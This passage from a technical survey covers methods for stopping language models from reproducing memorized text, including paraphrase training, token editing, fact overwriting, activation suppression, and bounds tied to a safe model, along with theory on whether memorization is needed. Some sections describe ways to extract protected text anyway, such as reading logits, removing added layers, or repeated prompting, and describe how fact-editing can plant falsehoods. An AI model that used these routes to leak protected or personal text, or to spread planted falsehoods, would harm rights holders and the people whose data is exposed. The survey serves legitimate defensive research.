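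where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model before this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the average probability of each token in a 96-token passage from 0.99 to 0.9. The loss falls to 0.34 even if the paraphrase has become no more likely, and the chance of reproducing the whole passage falls from 38% to about 1 in 25,000.

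These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give the percentage of test passages for which the model's continuation matched more than half of the true text. The third gives the share of 11-token sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile.

| Version of the model | Web text | Books | Creative writing | Famous quotations recalled (%) | General knowledge (%) |
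| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 64.0 |
| Unlearning applied to the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 63.9 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 63.7 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 61.2 |

Unlearning erased the books it targeted and changed little else. ParaPO trained only on web passages, none of them from the tests, and still cut the copying of books by about 90%. It reduced book copying much less when it trained on random passages, which the model had mostly not memorized. Chen and colleagues infer that the model can distinguish memorized text from a paraphrase and learns to avoid memorized text in general. Five-token sequences overlapped with the Pile about as often as before, so the model seems to start on a familiar phrase and then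 diverge from it.

ParaPO lowered the model's score on quotations. The method doesn't distinguish protected text from other memorized text, so it suppresses the Gettysburg Address along with the novels. The model also lost 4.5 points on a mathematics test.

To get the quotations back, Chen and colleagues trained a version that lets the system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model, turn copying on or off. Training rewarded the paraphrase in pairs marked "Copying: No" and the original in pairs marked "Copying: Yes". They used this method on Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, and mixed in ordinary preference data. With copying allowed, the model recalled 27.5% of the quotations, compared with 28.0% before. With copying forbidden, matches on web text fell from 19.9% to 7.6%, but one score for following instructions also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9.

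As Chen and colleagues say, a switch can only work if the text is still in the model. An operator who controls the system prompt can keep copying off, but someone who has downloaded the weights can turn it on.

### Changing chosen words

Obliviate adapts the idea behind the goldfish loss to a model that has already memorized a text. The developer supplies the passage, and the program picks one token after every five as a target. Training then combines two losses:

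L = λ₁ × L_forget + λ₂ × L_maintain

Suppose the true word at a target position is "harbour", and the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.90, "port" 0.06 and "bay" 0.04. The program deletes "harbour" and rescales the rest to 0.6 for "port" and 0.4 for "bay". (The real method uses the ten most probable tokens.) L_forget measures how far the model's probabilities are from this new distribution. L_maintain measures how far the probabilities at all other positions have moved from the original model's, so it penalizes changes there. The ordinary training loss at those positions would have taught the model the rest of the passage even more firmly.

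The program skips any token the model gives a probability of 100%, because it has no sensible alternative to promote. These tokens are presumably among the best memorized, but changing the targeted tokens around them still disrupts the passage.

Russinovich and Salem tested four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on ten invented articles of about 380 words until it could recite them. They also used excerpts from ten well-known books, including a Harry Potter novel. They prompted the edited models from several starting points, with and without random sampling, and kept the worst result. The longest match with an invented article fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5.

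That figure probably counts the longest unbroken run of shared words. The paper calls its measure a common subsequence, which would allow gaps, but two unrelated texts of this length would then share far more than five words. A model that copied the whole article and changed about every sixth word would also score around five, so the score alone doesn't rule out copying. When the researchers edited only one token in about fifty, the longest match was 68 tokens, which fits the same pattern. As evidence against such copying, they report a steep fall in shared word pairs and print a continuation that turns into a completely different text.

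Another test was to find the shortest prompt that would make a model produce each of the first five sentences of the Harry Potter book. After the edit, that prompt was longer than the sentence itself, and about as long as the prompt needed for reworded sentences the model had never seen.

General ability barely changed, with most benchmark scores moving by less than a point. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which lost about two points on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Performance dropped significantly without L_maintain, and editing every token made the model repeat words.

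### Overwriting a personal fact

Obliviate lowers the probability of a word so that the model produces another, while Whiteout, the method of Ha and colleagues, specifies the replacement. When a person asks for protection, the model's owner picks a false value, such as a random birth date, an address that a postal database confirms doesn't exist, or an email address at an invalid domain. The model then generates roughly ten varied sentences that state the false value, and the owner trains the model on them using ordinary training. For reasoning models, the training text must also include invented reasoning steps that lead to the false answer.

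The method trains the model to give a false date and needs no separate term to suppress the true one. Probabilities add up to 1, so if training raises the false date to 0.99 for a given question, the true date can have at most 0.01. The overwriting loss, −log p(false date), can't go below zero, so training has a natural stopping point. Many unlearning methods add a term, log p(true date), that rewards a low probability for the true date and can fall without limit. Ha and colleagues blame this lack of a limit for much of the damage that unlearning does.

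The researchers tested seven models: six open ones of 3 to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked the open models about 21 public figures and 29 invented people. The models already contained the public figures' birthdays. Where a smaller model had no consistent email or home address for someone, the researchers planted one before the edit. Before the edit, the open models gave the true answer to at least 88% of direct questions on average. Afterwards they never gave it, even when the researchers described the person without naming them or asked for a different answer ten times in a row.

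Ten sentences were enough for a fact the model had learned from up to 1,000 examples, and 100 for one learned from 10,000. The team protected four birthdays and two addresses of public buildings in GPT-4o-mini, and each edit cost about 14 cents to make and test. The edited models still correctly answered questions about the professions, education and works of the five public figures the team checked.

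Unlearning and refusal training also blocked every disclosure but severely damaged the models. Llama 3.2's score on an easy science test fell from 0.79 to 0.29 after one unlearning method. This comparison is somewhat unfair to unlearning, which developers normally combine with a set of texts whose content the model should keep. Ha and colleagues left that set out because Whiteout doesn't need one.

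### Suppressing features while the model runs

Two other methods change the model's activations and leave its original weights alone. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to have one recognizable meaning.

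For each feature, SCOPE estimates the probability that it is more active on a protected text than on a general one. A feature that is equally likely to be more active on either scores 0.5, and one that is always more active on protected text scores 1. SCOPE takes the 1,000 highest-scoring features and, as the model generates text, sets any of them to zero when its activity passes a threshold. It then converts the edited feature values back into ordinary activations.

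The test ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on CoTaEval's news articles and books. SCOPE's output was less similar to the original text than a randomly chosen rival method's in 68.5% to 71.7% of comparisons. The figure was 63% to 67% for R-CAD, the best rival, and 7% to 16% for the unprotected models. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about half a point. Amplifying the same features made Llama 3 copy more, which is good evidence that they contribute to copying.

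Win rates only rank methods against each other, so they don't show how much protected text still gets through. The features correspond to things like dialogue between characters and turns in a plot, which are as much a part of a novel from 1820 as one from 2020. Copyright status isn't part of a text's meaning, so SCOPE may be suppressing a kind of writing that resembles its protected samples. On other books from the same collection, however, Gemma 2 kept its score and Llama 3 lost about two points, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind.

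*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* looks for memorization by position instead of by subject. It compares a model's probability for each token with that of a reference model that has had less exposure to the text, much as TRAP does during training. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the model's advantage. From the activations at such positions the method computes a probe direction u and a correction direction v. When |u·h| exceeds a threshold, it changes the activations h to

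h − β (u·h) v

and otherwise it does nothing. The reference model is needed only for this calibration. Suppression was comparable to that of strong alternatives, for a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of methods that train the model further.

### A bottleneck before the output layer

In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) add a layer just before the one that turns activations into next-token probabilities. They reason that exact recitation depends on fine detail in the final activations, while grammar and meaning survive some loss of that detail.

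For each position, the new layer produces a mean, a spread and a weight. During training, it passes on a random sample drawn from these instead of the exact activations. Its loss is the usual next-token loss plus penalties for precise values and for spreading weight over many positions. A detail therefore gets through only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalties. After training, the layer uses the means and adds no noise. The rest of the model stays frozen throughout. The training data are reasoning exercises, so the developer doesn't need to know which books the model has memorized.

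El Zein and colleagues counted the 100-token windows in each book whose ending the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing. They also trained an ordinary extra layer in the same place, to see how much of the effect came from the bottleneck itself. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Book | Original model | Ordinary extra layer | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
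| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1,264 | 698 | 163 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

Adding and training any layer accounts for much of the reduction, but the bottleneck reduces extraction much further for most books. *Crime and Punishment* is the exception, with two-thirds of its windows still extractable. With the bottleneck, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 64.0 to 59.8. It fell nearly as much with the ordinary layer, so the loss probably comes from the extra training rather than the compression. Qwen3 8B's score on the same test barely fell. Both models generated text 9% to 10% more slowly.

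El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that nothing leaves the original weights. Anyone who has those weights can take the layer out.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | What it changes | What researchers tested it on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaPO | A sample of memorized passages, not necessarily protected ones, and paraphrases of them | The weights | Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters; web text, books, creative writing |
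| Obliviate | The exact text of each passage | The weights, aimed at about one token in six | Four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters; ten invented articles and ten book excerpts |
| Whiteout | The person, the fact and a false value | The weights | Seven models; birthdays, emails, addresses |
| SCOPE | Samples of protected and general text, and a sparse autoencoder for that model | Activations during writing | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B; news and books |
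| Information bottleneck | Nothing about the protected text | One added layer | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B; up to 14 books |

### Finding the passages

Obliviate can only edit a passage that someone has already found. Searching a whole training set for memorized text takes a lot of computation, and quick searches produce many false positives. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched ten million sentences for text that OLMo 7B had memorized. Their first pass gave the model the true text up to each token and checked its prediction of the next one, which produced 6,831 candidates. When the model was given only the opening of each candidate and had to continue from its own output, it reproduced only 634 of them.

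Defenders can answer that the person who complains can usually supply the passage, since a publisher has the book and a judge knows her own address. But editing then happens only after a complaint, and it doesn't help people who never learn that a model has memorized their details. Ha and colleagues also assume that a regulator has already checked who is asking and what the true fact is. ParaPO, the bottleneck, and edits that use the curvature of the training loss to choose what to remove don't need a list of protected works.

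### Passages outside the training examples

An edit may also stop the model from reproducing one passage but not the next one on the page. ParaPO provides the best evidence against this concern, since training on web text reduced copying from books. The bottleneck's training also included none of the books used to test it. The evidence for Obliviate covers only the passages it edited.

Even an edited passage can come back by another route. Hakimi and colleagues changed what a few neurons contribute to the prediction of chosen words, with at most five such changes per passage. With greedy sampling, OLMo 7B still reproduced 14.5% of the 634 passages. When they allowed 21 attempts with different ways of choosing tokens, the figure rose to 24.5%. Twenty changes per passage brought it down to 2%, but the model then went wrong in 53% of other contexts that called for the same words. An older editing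 method, REVS, did worse than theirs on OLMo 7B and better on three other models, so a result on one model is a poor guide to the next. (Whether further training brings edited text back is a separate question.)

### False statements about real people

Whiteout protects a person by making the model output false information about them. More than 80% of the edited models' answers matched the planted value exactly, and a user cannot tell that the answer is invented. Ha and colleagues limit the harm by choosing addresses where nobody lives. They prefer a false answer to a refusal because a refusal leaves the true fact in the model, where a cleverly worded prompt can extract it.

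The same technique works on facts that nobody should change. With five sentences, it made two open models place the White House in Salt Lake City, and with five more it made them date the start of the First World War to 1873. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some of these edits, including the one about the White House. Ha and colleagues want model owners to check who is requesting an edit and to block changes to historical facts, but neither measure would stop someone from editing a downloaded model and sharing it.

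### Many requests

A popular model could receive thousands of requests, and the small side effects of each edit may add up. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits to OLMo 7B one after another. After 50 edits, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 16.6 to 17.9. After 100, it averaged about 69, and the increase ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. With REVS, perplexity rose by only 2.1, but 26% of the passages were still recoverable.

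Unlearning seems to have the same weakness. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports a rapid decline in Llama 3 8B after only 25 successive unlearning requests. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) finds that damage builds up as a model unlearns one fact after another, and concludes that unlearning is more disruptive than editing. The decline isn't inevitable, since a method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) kept the model close to a retrained one through five rounds of 80 examples each.

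Whiteout addresses this by handling requests together. When it protected 500 birthdays in each of three small models, none leaked, and benchmark scores fell by at most three points. A developer could collect requests for a month, then apply them along with all earlier requests to the original weights, to avoid stacking edits.

Books are a larger job. A 100,000-word novel is as long as about 260 of the articles in the Obliviate experiment, which edited ten.

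## The case for bounding how far a model may depart from a safe one

Edits to a finished model come with no proof that they work, and differential privacy provides a proof but makes the model much less capable. Some researchers want a guarantee that covers every prompt and leaves the trained model unchanged. They compare the model with a safe one, trained without the protected material, which could reproduce a page of a protected novel only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. If a system's output distribution provably stays close to the safe model's, the system is almost as unlikely to copy the page.

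This approach applies the protection during sampling rather than to the weights. Differential privacy covers the entire model, which is more than copyright requires. A model could store every book it was trained on without infringing copyright, as long as its output doesn't reproduce them.

### Near access-freeness

To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarity by coincidence is lawful. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical condition, near access-freeness. For each protected work C there is a model safe_C that had no access to C. A model p meets the condition with budget K if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

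Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ K

where Δ measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. In the strict version, Δ is the maximum divergence: the largest value, over all possible texts, of log₂ [p(text) / safe_C(text)]. It follows that for any set of outputs E, such as all close copies of one page,

p(E | x) ≤ 2^K × safe_C(E | x)

Suppose the safe model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and K is 100 bits. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, the protected model can produce the passage with a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰. If a billion people each sent a billion prompts, the chance that any of them saw the passage would be at most about one in a trillion.

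The same budget would not protect a phone number. A model that has never seen a random ten-digit number still has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, so any budget above about 33 bits allows the protected model to output the number every time. Vyas and colleagues designed the condition only for copyright and note that leaking even a few bits about a person can be a serious breach of privacy.

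If a user pastes a page into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too, so the condition allows the copy. Vyas and colleagues consider this the right result, because nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a copyrighted page into it.

### Why the average version promises less

The condition also has a version that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the same logarithm over the texts that p produces. A model can keep this average within a limit and still reproduce a protected passage often. Suppose the safe model again gives a passage probability 10⁻⁶⁰, and another model reproduces that passage half the time but otherwise behaves like the safe model. The passage adds 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 10⁻⁶⁰) ≈ 99 bits to the average, and all other texts together subtract half a bit. This model therefore meets a KL limit of 100 bits,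 while the strict version with the same limit would cap the passage's probability at about 10⁻³⁰.

Vyas and colleagues prove a similar limit for the KL version, but only if the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its average. The definition doesn't guarantee this condition.

### Combining models that saw different books

To build a model that meets the condition, a developer can split the training data so that no protected work is in both halves, and train one model on each half. Each protected work is then missing from at least one model's training data, and that model can serve as the safe model for that work. The combined model gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts add up to 1.

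Suppose each model recites a different novel half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. The smaller of the two models' probabilities for either novel is zero, so the combined model never recites either one, and K is only 1 bit. The less the two models agree, the larger K becomes. If a work can appear in up to m training items, the developer must split the training data into m + 1 parts to be sure that one part lacks it, and each model then learns from less data.

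Working with the probabilities of entire texts is impractical because there are too many possible texts, so Vyas and colleagues combined their language models one token at a time. The combination of two 350-million-parameter models, trained on different halves of a web dataset, predicted text slightly better than either model alone, probably because averaging two models cancels some of their errors.

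*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) argues that when two models are combined token by token with fixed, equal weights, one can dominate for a long stretch and reproduce text it memorized. The paper's method, CP-Fuse, instead adjusts the weights based on the text generated so far. If that text is much more probable under one model, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other until the growing text is about equally probable under both. A memorized passage is probable under only one of the models, so it should break off.

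In a deliberately hard test, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models for 50 passes over separate sets of 3,000 stories, abstracts or programs, until the models reproduced them from memory. CP-Fuse reduced the copying by a factor of more than 25. But it needs two models whose training sets share no protected work, and commercial models don't come in such pairs. Copies of a popular novel would also end up in both training sets, which is a problem for TRAP too.

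TokenSwap (2025) needs only a large model and a small one. It uses the small model's probabilities for a list of common words, such as "the", "from" and "was", and keeps the large model's probabilities for all other words. Small models memorize less, so the small model may choose a different common word from the one in the memorized text. The output then diverges from that text, much as it does at a gap left by the goldfish loss. The method is a heuristic with no proven bound. A small model may also have memorized the most famous passages, and each language needs its own word list.

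### How Anchored Decoding works

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do without the matched halves. They take a capable "risky" model, which may have trained on anything, and a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The system should stay as close as it can to the risky model's distribution r while keeping within the budget around the safe model's distribution s:

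minimize KL(p ‖ r) subject to KL(p ‖ s) ≤ K

The program solves this for each next token separately, with a small budget for each. The expected divergences of the individual steps add up to the divergence of the whole text, so if the small budgets total at most K, the whole text meets the condition. For one token the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

p = (1/Z) × s^(λ/(1+λ)) × r^(1/(1+λ))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is 0, p is simply the risky model, and as λ grows p approaches the safe model. A quick numerical search finds the λ that just uses up the budget.

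Suppose the risky model is reciting a novel and gives the true next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.01. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats all other words as one alternative. Using the risky model unchanged would mean departing from the safe one by 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). With a limit of 0.5 nats, the true word's probability falls to 0.22. Where the two models nearly agree, say 0.6 against 0.5, the departure is only 0.02 nats and the program uses the risky model unchanged.

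A fixed budget per token would waste most of the allowance on easy words. He and colleagues therefore let the program save what it doesn't spend. At token t, counting from 0, the budget is

k_t = max(0, (t + 1) × k − nats spent so far − prefix debt)

With k = 0.5 and no debt, if ten easy tokens use 0.1 nats each, the eleventh can use up to 4.5 nats. That could be enough for an unusual name that only the risky model has learned. It could also be enough for one memorized word, but that would use up the unused budget and leave only 0.5 nats for the next word.

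The prefix debt reduces the budget for suspicious prompts. For each token in the prompt, the program compares the two models' probabilities, then averages the five largest log ratios in the risky model's favour. If that average is 4 nats and k is 0.5, the budget is zero for the first eight tokens, so the safe model alone generates them. The limit is strictest at the start because copying usually began early in the risky model's continuations.

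Both models have to divide text into the same tokens, and the existing safe models divided it differently from popular ones. He and colleagues therefore trained TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. They also made a version of the method that works byte by byte, for pairs of models that use different tokens.

### Results for six model pairs

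The tests paired two safe models, TinyComma and the larger Comma 7B, with three risky ones: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. The models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. A single score combined six measures of exact and near-exact copying, and ranged from 0%, for as much copying as the risky model, to 100%, for as little as the safe model. Using the safe model as the target is fairer than using zero copying, since any two English texts share some phrases.

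Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of this gap while staying close to the risky model's fluency and factual accuracy. The table shows each method's best results with TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Another language model graded the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. The factual score is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

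| Method | Claims supported | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 |
| R-CAD | 37% | 3.4 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Anchored Decoding also had the best scores for the other five pairs. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage, because it is designed for two equally good models trained on different works but here combined a strong model with a weak one.

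For this pair, generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because the safe model is much smaller. The byte-by-byte version took 1.5 times as long, and the wait for the first byte rose from 0.14 to 3.6 seconds, mostly because of the prefix debt.

A large disagreement between the models can mean that the risky model is reciting training text, but it can also mean that it has learned something the safe model hasn't. Tight budgets therefore suppress rare facts. In one published example, the prompt asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU. With k = 0.1 the system described an American singer with an invented hit, and with k = 0.5 it gave her birthplace as Los Angeles. It got her nationality right only with k = 1. He and colleagues found that a better safe model reduces this loss, so progress with openly licensed training data would help too.

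### When the bound is empty

A budget of 0.5 nats per token can be too loose to prevent recitation, because it adds up to 100 nats over a 200-token reply, the length in these tests. Suppose a 50-token passage averages 2 nats of surprisal per token under the safe model. The safe model's probability for the passage is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³, and the strict version of the condition allows the protected system to multiply that by e¹⁰⁰. The chance of reciting the passage can then be as high as 1. The KL version doesn't exclude recitation either, since a system that recites the passage every time has a KL divergence of exactly 100 nats from the safe model.

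He et al. use k = 1.5 as a typical setting for high protection. That allows 300 nats over 200 tokens, enough to reproduce a 150-token passage of the same kind.

The method does better than its bound because the budget accumulates gradually. With k = 0.5, the system could recite the 50-token passage only at the end of the reply, after using none of its budget for 150 tokens. A recitation that starts immediately, as most do, runs out of budget after the first word or so. The measured drop in copying is therefore much better evidence for Anchored Decoding than the theorem. The theorem becomes informative for long passages, small budgets or text to which the safe model assigns very low probability.

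He and colleagues also tried the strict version, which caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times the safe model's. For a given reduction in copying, its output was more fluent but less factually accurate. The strict cap removes the problem with averages, but the total budget is calculated the same way.

Every version also depends on the safe model not having learned protected text. Openly licensed blogs and forums quote famous lines from novels, and if the safe model has learned those lines, staying close to it offers no protection against reproducing them.

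### Copies from models that meet the condition

Computer scientist Aloni Cohen argues in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness is the wrong property to prove, and constructs two models to show why.

The first uses the method of combining two halves. Suppose a training procedure also builds a lookup table from the ideas of each work to its full text. Asked for a rhyming book of advice about setting out in life, a model trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* returns the book every time. The other model was not trained on it and gives it a tiny probability, say 10⁻⁶⁰. The first model gives every other text a probability of zero, so the smaller of the two models' probabilities is also zero. Only the book is left, so rescaling raises its probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 1, and the combined model always recites it.

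The method sets K separately for each prompt, and for this one K comes to about 199 bits. The theorem still holds, but the bound is now too loose to guarantee anything, and the user doesn't know it. A system that fixes K in advance for all prompts, as Anchored Decoding does, avoids this particular failure.

Cohen's second construction works even with a fixed K, because the condition covers each reply separately. The safe model produces random bits, while the other model answers prompt 1 with the first 100 bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the next 100, and so on. Each answer is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the safe model, which a budget of 100 bits allows. A novel of 600,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 48,000 prompts to extract. With a budget below one bit, the model can still leak the data by slightly biasing its answers, but the user has to repeat each prompt many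 times.

The two constructions show that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee protection, though nobody would build either model on purpose and Cohen accepts that the condition may protect well in many ordinary settings. Cohen also reviews some practical evidence from Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's attack on image generators. Repeated attempts raised the chance of getting a copy from 0.4% to 13.6% with a picture's original caption, and from 8.5% to 77.4% with specially optimized prompts. The attackers tested a modified form of the method by Vyas and colleagues, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to the original.

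The condition also faces a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that closeness to a safe model would not be a defence once a copy has appeared. The condition is therefore useful only to the extent that it makes copies rare.

### The clean-room alternative

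Cohen would judge the whole interaction between a person and a model, including any number of prompts and the person's own editing. This approach follows clean-room practice, in which engineers who have not seen the original product build a compatible one from a description of what the original does.

The definition compares the real situation, where the model has trained on everything, with an imaginary one, where the developer has removed a work c and everything derived from it before training. A user is β-blameless if, for every such c, their chance in the imaginary situation of ending up with something substantially similar to c, or to any other work the data gives no access to, is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real situation. Someone who types out a novel from memory isn't blameless, so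 the guarantee doesn't cover them. Under mild assumptions, a model that recites a book when given only its ideas fails the test.

Cohen's proof that differentially private training protects such users requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. The guarantee is

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data gives access to. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ small enough to ignore, the risk κ is about 30 million times β. A user who accepts a 10% risk would need β to be around three in a billion. (Cohen's own illustration gives one in a million, which is looser than the formula allows.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so even this generous tolerance is barely within reach. The factor N assumes the worst about every work at once,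 and Cohen expects that further assumptions could reduce it a great deal.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough for pretraining "hopeless", so the realistic use is fine-tuning. Nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a rule that courts could apply without that check, under which the model's provider pays for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Forensic experts could examine the data to determine whether it does.

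### Weights and logits

Near access-freeness protects only the text the system samples. Vyas and colleagues say that the resulting model may contain a full description of its training data and that they do not try to prevent anyone from reconstructing it. Anchored Decoding leaves the risky model unchanged, so anyone with its weights can run it without the safe model, just as they could run it without an output filter.

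Logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities, offer a second way to extract protected text. An operator who lets customers see the risky model's logits reveals the memorized continuation, however the sampler then chooses tokens. Even the mixed probabilities reveal a lot. In the earlier example, the true next word had a probability of 0.22 in the mixture and 0.01 in the safe model. TinyComma is public, so a customer could compute both figures and see that the mixture makes this word 22 times as likely as the safe model does, while making the alternatives slightly less likely. The customer could then add the word to the prompt and ask for the next one, with a new budget each time. The prefix debt makes this harder, because the first tokens after a suspicious prompt come from the safe model alone and reveal nothing. To maintain the protection, an operator should still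 return only sampled text and limit how often one customer can ask for more of the same passage.

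## Whether a model can lose verbatim text and keep its abilities

The methods that change a model's training or weights all rest on the assumption that it can lose the wording of a text and keep most of what it learned from that text. Some theorists argue that this is impossible in general, because a learner that doesn't memorize has to be less accurate. If that holds for language models, these methods always make the model somewhat less capable.

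### Rare cases seen once

The best-known version of the argument is in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). It concerns programs that sort examples into classes, and it starts from the fact that real data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 1,000 labelled photographs, and 100 of these are each the only example of their kind, such as a species in an unusual pose. The labels of these 100 can't be worked out from the rest of the data. Fifty of the kinds each make up one in 1,000 of all bird photographs, and the other fifty each make up one in a million. Storing the first fifty labels lets the program name another 50 × 0.1% = 5% of new photographs correctly, while storing the other fifty adds only 0.005%. But each kind appears exactly once in the training data, so the program has no way to separate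 the common kinds from the rare ones. It has to store all 100 labels to be sure of gaining the full 5%.

Feldman's theorem puts this in general form:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. In the bird example τ is about 0.05%, and 100 × 0.05% gives the 5%. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, the second half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A program that doesn't fit them makes errors on about 7% more of new cases, when even the best program errs on about 15%.

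Here, a program has "memorized" a label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without that example. Storing the label "heron" for a photograph counts, even if the program stores none of the picture itself.

### From labels to whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which a model must retain more of a training example than its label. One is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each group of texts has its own hidden string of d random bits, and each training example is the opening of one of these strings, cut off at a random length. At test time, the model receives another opening from the same group and must predict the next bit. To predict accurately, a model that has seen one example from the group has to keep nearly all of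 it, because the bit it must predict could be at any position.

For the simplest version, with one group and no errors in the strings, they prove that a model whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must hold at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

about its training example, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first factor is the example's average length. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the model has to hold about 430 of some 500 bits. The result applies to any training algorithm and any kind of model.

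In a second task, each example has many features, but only a few identify its group and the rest are random. One example doesn't reveal which features identify the group, so an accurate model has to store a lot of irrelevant detail too. Brown and colleagues point out that unique records from small groups are also the data most likely to be sensitive.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows for three classification problems that a model needs to retain less detail about its training data when it has more examples. A new case has only a little in common with the training examples from its group. If at most a fraction ρ of the information a model holds about those examples is also information about the new case, the model needs at least 1/ρ bits about the training data for each useful bit. More examples raise ρ. With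 n examples of d features each, a model needs roughly d/n bits of excess detail in two of the problems and roughly d/4ⁿ in the third. With 10,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, the first two problems require 10,000 bits after one example and 1,000 after ten, while the third requires about 160 bits after only three.

### Why this doesn't require whole pages

These theorems apply to learners that come close to the best possible accuracy on specified kinds of data. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, calls it unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets. Feldman and colleagues extend their results to language models by analogy. They argue that a language model also sorts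 contexts by which token comes next and represents similar contexts in similar ways, so rare clusters of contexts should raise the same problem. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it for real text.

Even if the theorems do carry over, they don't show that a model must be able to reproduce a page of a novel. Feldman's original result covers only labels. The equivalent in a language model might be the year that follows "the treaty was signed in", which the model can store without the page around it. The results on whole examples measure how much information the model contains, and Brown and colleagues say that they don't directly settle whether anyone could feasibly get the data back out. (In their own experiments on artificial data, simple attacks did recover over 97% of the bits of once-seen examples.)

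The string task comes closest to regurgitation, but only because the model has to continue the same strings in testing as in training. It is a good stand-in for famous quotations and standard licence terms, where the right continuation is the original wording, but not for most novels, because hardly anyone needs the model to continue the original text except to get a copy.

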